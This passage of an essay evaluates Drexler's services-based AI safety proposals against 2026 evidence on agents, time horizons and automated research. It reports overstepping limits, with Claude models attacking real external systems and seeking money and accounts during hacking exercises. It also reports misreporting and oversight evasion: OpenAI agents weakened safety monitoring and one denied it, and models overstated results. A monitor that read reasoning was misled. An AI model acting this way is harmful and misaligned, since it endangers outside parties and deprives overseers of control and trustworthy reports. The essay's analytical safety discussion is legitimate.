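Drexler argues that the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction doesn't arise here, because the plan already includes steps for revising it. This is true of the organisation as designed, but less clear for any single component, which might still be a very capable general model with unintended habits from its training.

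People wouldn't have to understand everything the models do. In forum comments, Drexler distinguished between how a plan is produced and the actions it proposes. The planning models may exchange messages that no human can read, much as engineers already rely on calculations they could not follow by hand. But a plan has to specify concrete actions, and reviewers can favour plans with clear explanations that withstand scrutiny. Drexler concedes a point here to Ngo, who had argued that people aren't clever enough to specify the best cognitive structures. In an open agency, training can find those structures, and people specify only the roles and reporting lines.

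The design also differs from the task space of the 2019 report, which Drexler now described as relatively "flat". He thought stable patterns of delegation were closer to how developers were using language models.

In those comments, Drexler answered an objection that splitting up an intelligent system either loses "the heart of intelligence" or leaves a general AI in one of the compartments, with the whole alignment problem inside it. He replied that he wasn't assuming any limit on the components' intelligence, and that diverse systems in opposed roles are unlikely to collude. The second claim depends largely on how diverse the systems are, and Barnett's point about shared base models is a problem for it. Drexler thought developers could create enough differences through training, fine-tuning and instructions.

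Readers of the open agency proposal also complained that it would be slow, since an organisation that drafts, criticises and compares plans may lose to a hostile agent that simply acts. Drexler answered that bounded systems could do the engineering, planning and mock attacks needed to build strong physical defences before any hostile agent existed. Later agents could then plan whatever they liked "but with limited effect". He compared this to bolting a table to the floor so that nobody can flip it. Section 32 had made the same argument with less detail about the work, and McCluskey's doubt about who would get there first still applies.

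### From forecasts to options

Since June 2024 Drexler has developed these ideas in a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*, several of which directly update the 2019 argument. "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" (January 2025) proposes making a system safe through its structure, so that no single component has to be trustworthy. "Orchestrating Intelligence" (June 2025) restates claim 1 for an industry built on general models, where, in the words of its subtitle, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". On this view, a large model that interprets requests and passes work to other models is one more specialist. This fits foundation models neatly into the theory, but it makes claim 1 hard to refute, because any general system that delegates work now counts as a specialist in delegation.

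In "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" (November 2025), Drexler argues that models can represent goals and pursue them when a task calls for it, without being organised around any lasting goal of their own. He reasons that evolution gave every animal a drive to survive because animals without one left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks and don't score them on their own survival. He admits that the title drops important qualifiers, and he still counts deceptive behaviour and the gaming of rewards as real risks, but he treats them as engineering and governance problems rather than inevitable results of capability. He had been gloomier on this point in his 2023 review, where he wrote that competition among AI systems favours agent-like tendencies over many generations, and that "AI evolution can be fast".

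Other essays in the series concern what governments might do with powerful services. Drexler argues that great abundance would make it less attractive to gamble on winning everything. He assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. If two rivals hold half of the world's resources each, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand, then for either of them:

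- growth with an equal split: ln(500 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 6.9
- raising that share from 50% to 90%: ln(900 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.6

The extra share adds less than a tenth of what the growth does, so it isn't worth much risk of losing the growth. Drexler notes that the calculation treats the expansion as a single large step. It also leaves out fear, since a country may want the larger share so that its rival can't use it as a weapon. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't remove this fear, and proposes verification and purely defensive weapons to address it.

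*Framework for a Hypercapable World* draws the series together after 27 articles. Drexler says in it that AI development has continued in the direction he described, with systems of many components now dominant and "agentic" products mostly organising bounded tasks. His outside evidence is a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research, which is early for a judgement about agents. He also says the project isn't an exercise in prediction: "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." In 2019, though, he had called the services model mostly descriptive. Planners can use an account of what people could build, but what people go on to build can't prove it wrong.

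The series has had a mixed reception. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had followed Drexler's work on AI for over a decade, wrote a guide to it in 2026, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He said that Drexler had a deeper vision of how future technology might work than anyone else he knew, and that other perspectives could feel hollow afterwards. He also warned that the essays are abstract and dense, and that readers tend to reduce them to a simpler claim and reject that instead.

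Some readers who followed Cotton-Barratt's link to the *Framework* essay were unimpressed. Drexler discloses at the end that Anthropic's model Claude picked out and summarised the core ideas of the series, and that he steered the revisions and edited the result. One commenter reported that AI-detection software rated the text as substantially machine-written. Another went through it line by line and called it "badly written slop", objecting that it never explains phrases such as "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". Cotton-Barratt had found the essay valuable, but decided that he had probably needed the background to appreciate it, and stopped recommending it as a starting point.

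The guide also lists questions that Drexler says little about, and these gaps are more damaging than the complaints about style. The questions include how concentrated the industry will become, how his hypercapable world might go badly wrong, and when people would want agents even if powerful non-agentic systems were available. A participant in the 2019 discussion commented that Drexler had also ignored such questions when others raised them then. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler might not see them as his to answer and might find them a distraction from his main message.

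## Do today's AI agents fit the proposal?

Drexler has written little about when people would want agents, but by 2026 many people were paying for them. Most of these products are LLM agents, which are large language models that run in a loop with tools and memory to carry out multi-step tasks. Drexler argued against unitary agents, which pursue their own long-term goals across all domains. An LLM agent need not be a unitary agent, so heavy use of LLM agents doesn't by itself show that anybody wants a unitary one.

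### One general model in many roles

Claim 1 is that general ability will come from composing many specialised services. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), suggests a way to test it. The paper cites Drexler's model as a precedent and argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general by itself. Evidence of this would be a network that routinely solves tasks across many fields that no single member can solve. In the paper's example of a financial report, one agent gathers market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. If a single model could do all of this as well and as cheaply, that would count against Claim 1.

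The leading products fall somewhere between these cases because they are general models working inside structured software. Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show how much that software matters. A model takes the test through a harness, a program that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

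The adapted setup therefore raised the older model's score by 37 points and the newer one's by 30. Drexler's supporters can point out that the structure around a model decides much of what it can do, though here that structure contained one general model rather than a team of specialists. The scores also fit Shah's forecast that integrated systems will gradually replace structured ones, because the newer model needed less help. But the smaller gain is weak evidence for this, since scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a high-scoring model can improve.

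Anthropic offered a larger example in September 2026, when it said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

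If every agent ran for the full 21 hours, the search took just under 20,000 agent-hours, which is more than two years of work for a single agent. That is a large gain in speed, but it may not be the gain in ability that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, excludes this sort of work from its measure of long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of looking for needles in a haystack of ten million words, which many workers could easily split between them.

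Under Drexler's revised account, in which a general model fills many roles, 950 copies of one model count as specialised services, but they mostly don't under his 2019 account, which described separately built systems. Tomašev and colleagues expect real specialists to remain in use because a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs and a narrower one may stay slightly cheaper even if prices fall. But they also expect that agents in a group may be copies of a single base model, which would help them work together. Drexler would want less of this cooperation, since he relies on components with opposed roles to catch one another's mistakes.

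Part of the case for a patchwork has also weakened since Tomašev and colleagues made it. They noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours, so a group could add a lot to what one model could do. Models have since become much better at long tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes as countless models that work together and complete weeks-long tasks without supervision. This is a collective, but every member is a generalist, as in Ngo's version. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) recommends watching for general intelligence in both single agents and networks. That seems sensible while nobody can tell whether it will appear first in an agent or a network.

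### Was there time to prepare?

Claim 2 is that services at a superintelligent level can precede unitary agents. The strongest evidence against it would be a system with lasting goals of its own that appeared while services were still mediocre. No such system has appeared, and ordinary chatbots came before LLM agents. How good the services have become is harder to judge because it depends so much on the kind of work.

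METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra horizons aren't strictly comparable.

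The same agents did much worse where nobody could check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons at 80% reliability. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while those from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer.

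Agents that write and run software arrived while AI judgement on open-ended questions was still unreliable. This is close to the order Wei Dai feared, in which services that could foresee harm arrive late. People preparing for more dangerous systems can get a lot of engineering from AI, but much less help deciding what to build.

Agents also followed chatbots quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's staff still mostly used ChatGPT for work through August 2025. By June 2026, 99.8% of their output tokens (the small units of text that models generate) came from Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, according to Axios's *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Companies now sell Dai's combination of a plan maker, a plan executor and an internet connection as an ordinary product.

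Some of the defensive work came only after things had gone wrong. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, after discovering this, it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Drexler could fairly reply that his period of preparation ends when a powerful unitary agent arrives, which hasn't happened yet. On that reading, the period is under way, and nobody knows how much is left. He never promised that it would be long, and in his 2023 review, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

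### What are people buying?

Demand for LLM agents is strong. The number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to SmarterX's summary of a study by OpenAI and three American universities. By May, 81% of users had asked for something that would take a person at least half an hour, and 26% of individual users had set a task that would take a person eight hours or more. The 99.8% figure for OpenAI's staff is less informative, because they work for the company that makes the product and because the figure is a share of tokens. An agent generates far more text than a chatbot while doing a job, so its share of tokens exaggerates its share of the useful work.

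These numbers support Gwern's prediction that users would want AI systems to act as well as advise. They count less against Drexler's claim 3, that unitary agents offer no compelling value over services, than they might seem to, because he always allowed services to act. Someone who asks Codex to repair a program is buying a bounded result. Evidence against claim 3 would be customers paying for systems that choose their own aims and carry on indefinitely, or gaining some advantage from such systems that they couldn't get one task at a time.

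OpenAI's data show that its researchers still intervene often. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once. This doesn't establish that people prefer to keep control, since they may step in only because the agents still need help, and might happily stop once the agents no longer need it.

Disagreement over the word "unitary" makes the claim harder to test. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes an exchange between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts. Krier objected that the group's scenario assumes capabilities must come packaged in "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that it predicts many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, because Krier was asking whether any one system has goals coherent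 enough to make it a single agent. A world with thousands of unitary agents would still contain the kind of system Drexler thought unnecessary.

One of Boudry's readers argued that the difference will soon disappear, because agents already pursue goals for about an hour and that time keeps doubling, so agents with coherent long-term goals should follow. METR's figures alone are not enough to support this argument, since a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a goal persists. An agent could complete a month-long engineering job and have no goal afterwards. Still, longer jobs give an agent more chances to do things nobody asked for.

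### Automated research with people still in it

Claim 4, that people can automate AI research without a self-improving agent, is about how AI improves, not how quickly. A company could automate its research the way Drexler describes and see progress accelerate a great deal or hardly at all.

The form of recursive improvement that Drexler proposed has held up well. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, rather than a lone machine that redesigns itself. Agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future versions of Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in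 recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its research agents produced.

One difference from the 2019 picture is that Drexler imagined a separate tool for each research job, whereas the labs use general models to help build the next model in the same family. No model rewrites itself, but a hidden flaw in one generation might influence the training of the next. The division of labour may not last either. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

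Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in October, less than two months before the Kavukcuoglu interview. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The finding and the interview can both be right if AI does much of the work but the remaining human steps limit the overall speed, as Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law would suggest. OpenAI thinks its agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, though probably by less than the growth in code and experiments implies. A heavily redacted METR study reported a possible twofold speed-up at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time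 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

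Agents did worst when they had to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models in the test had never seen it. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one invention, and the percentages could be quite different for another, but they fit the wider pattern of strong execution and weak judgement.

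Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development isn't sufficient for superintelligence. Claim 4 doesn't require it to be sufficient, but Drexler's larger forecast of services that can do everything does.

OpenAI's pause also provides some evidence on Drexler's hope that people could monitor this process from outside without slowing it. In August OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. So the controls slowed work on the most capable model, but total use of computing power barely changed.

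### Agents that went too far

Claim 5 is that bounded tasks and structured systems keep AI behaviour bounded. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examined four incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it attacked real outside systems.

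Every exercise had a definite goal and end point. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to hide evidence. It did find recklessness and biased reasoning that led models to explain away signs that their surroundings were real. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures but withdrew that description after a fuller investigation. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, though most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered little opportunity for one.

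The agents used unbounded means to pursue goals that stayed bounded. In one incident, the model looked for money and online accounts because it needed them for its next step. Drexler's argument that a bounded task gives no reason to acquire resources works best for short tasks like translation. These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for new resources to be useful before the task ended. Limiting the goal is therefore weaker protection when the task is long and the agent can act on the world.

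Other findings support his emphasis on structure. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and they ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

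Drexler had proposed monitoring what components do, without needing to understand their internal reasoning. Anthropic's tests gave this idea some support. Its filters for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a filter on dangerous actions would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the incident was a simulation. Critics built from language models could fail in the same way, since a component can mislead its critic without any plan to collude.

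OpenAI's cases are harder to blame on missing barriers, because some of its agents interfered with barriers that were already in place to restrain them. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

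Boudry would still dispute that such systems want power. He distinguishes the goals of animals, which come with a lasting sense of self and an urge to survive, from the narrow targets that people give to software. He calls a model's deception only apparent, because the model's own survival is not at stake. In support, he quotes Drexler, who likewise treats such faults as engineering problems. But Boudry wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents, because natural selection among them could eventually produce real drives.

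Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more worried. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Even without an instinct for survival, a model that has learned to do whatever scores well could resist correction because correction would lower its score.

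The incidents fit Boudry's account of motives reasonably well, since Anthropic found no aim beyond the exercise. But his account offers little comfort about behaviour, because people now give agents tasks all day, even if a model may sit idle without one, as he says. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and often strays from what its user meant, which is the pattern that concerns Christiano. Anthropic's findings about causes were less clear. Biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Extra alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

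METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report bears on how long such faults will stay manageable. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
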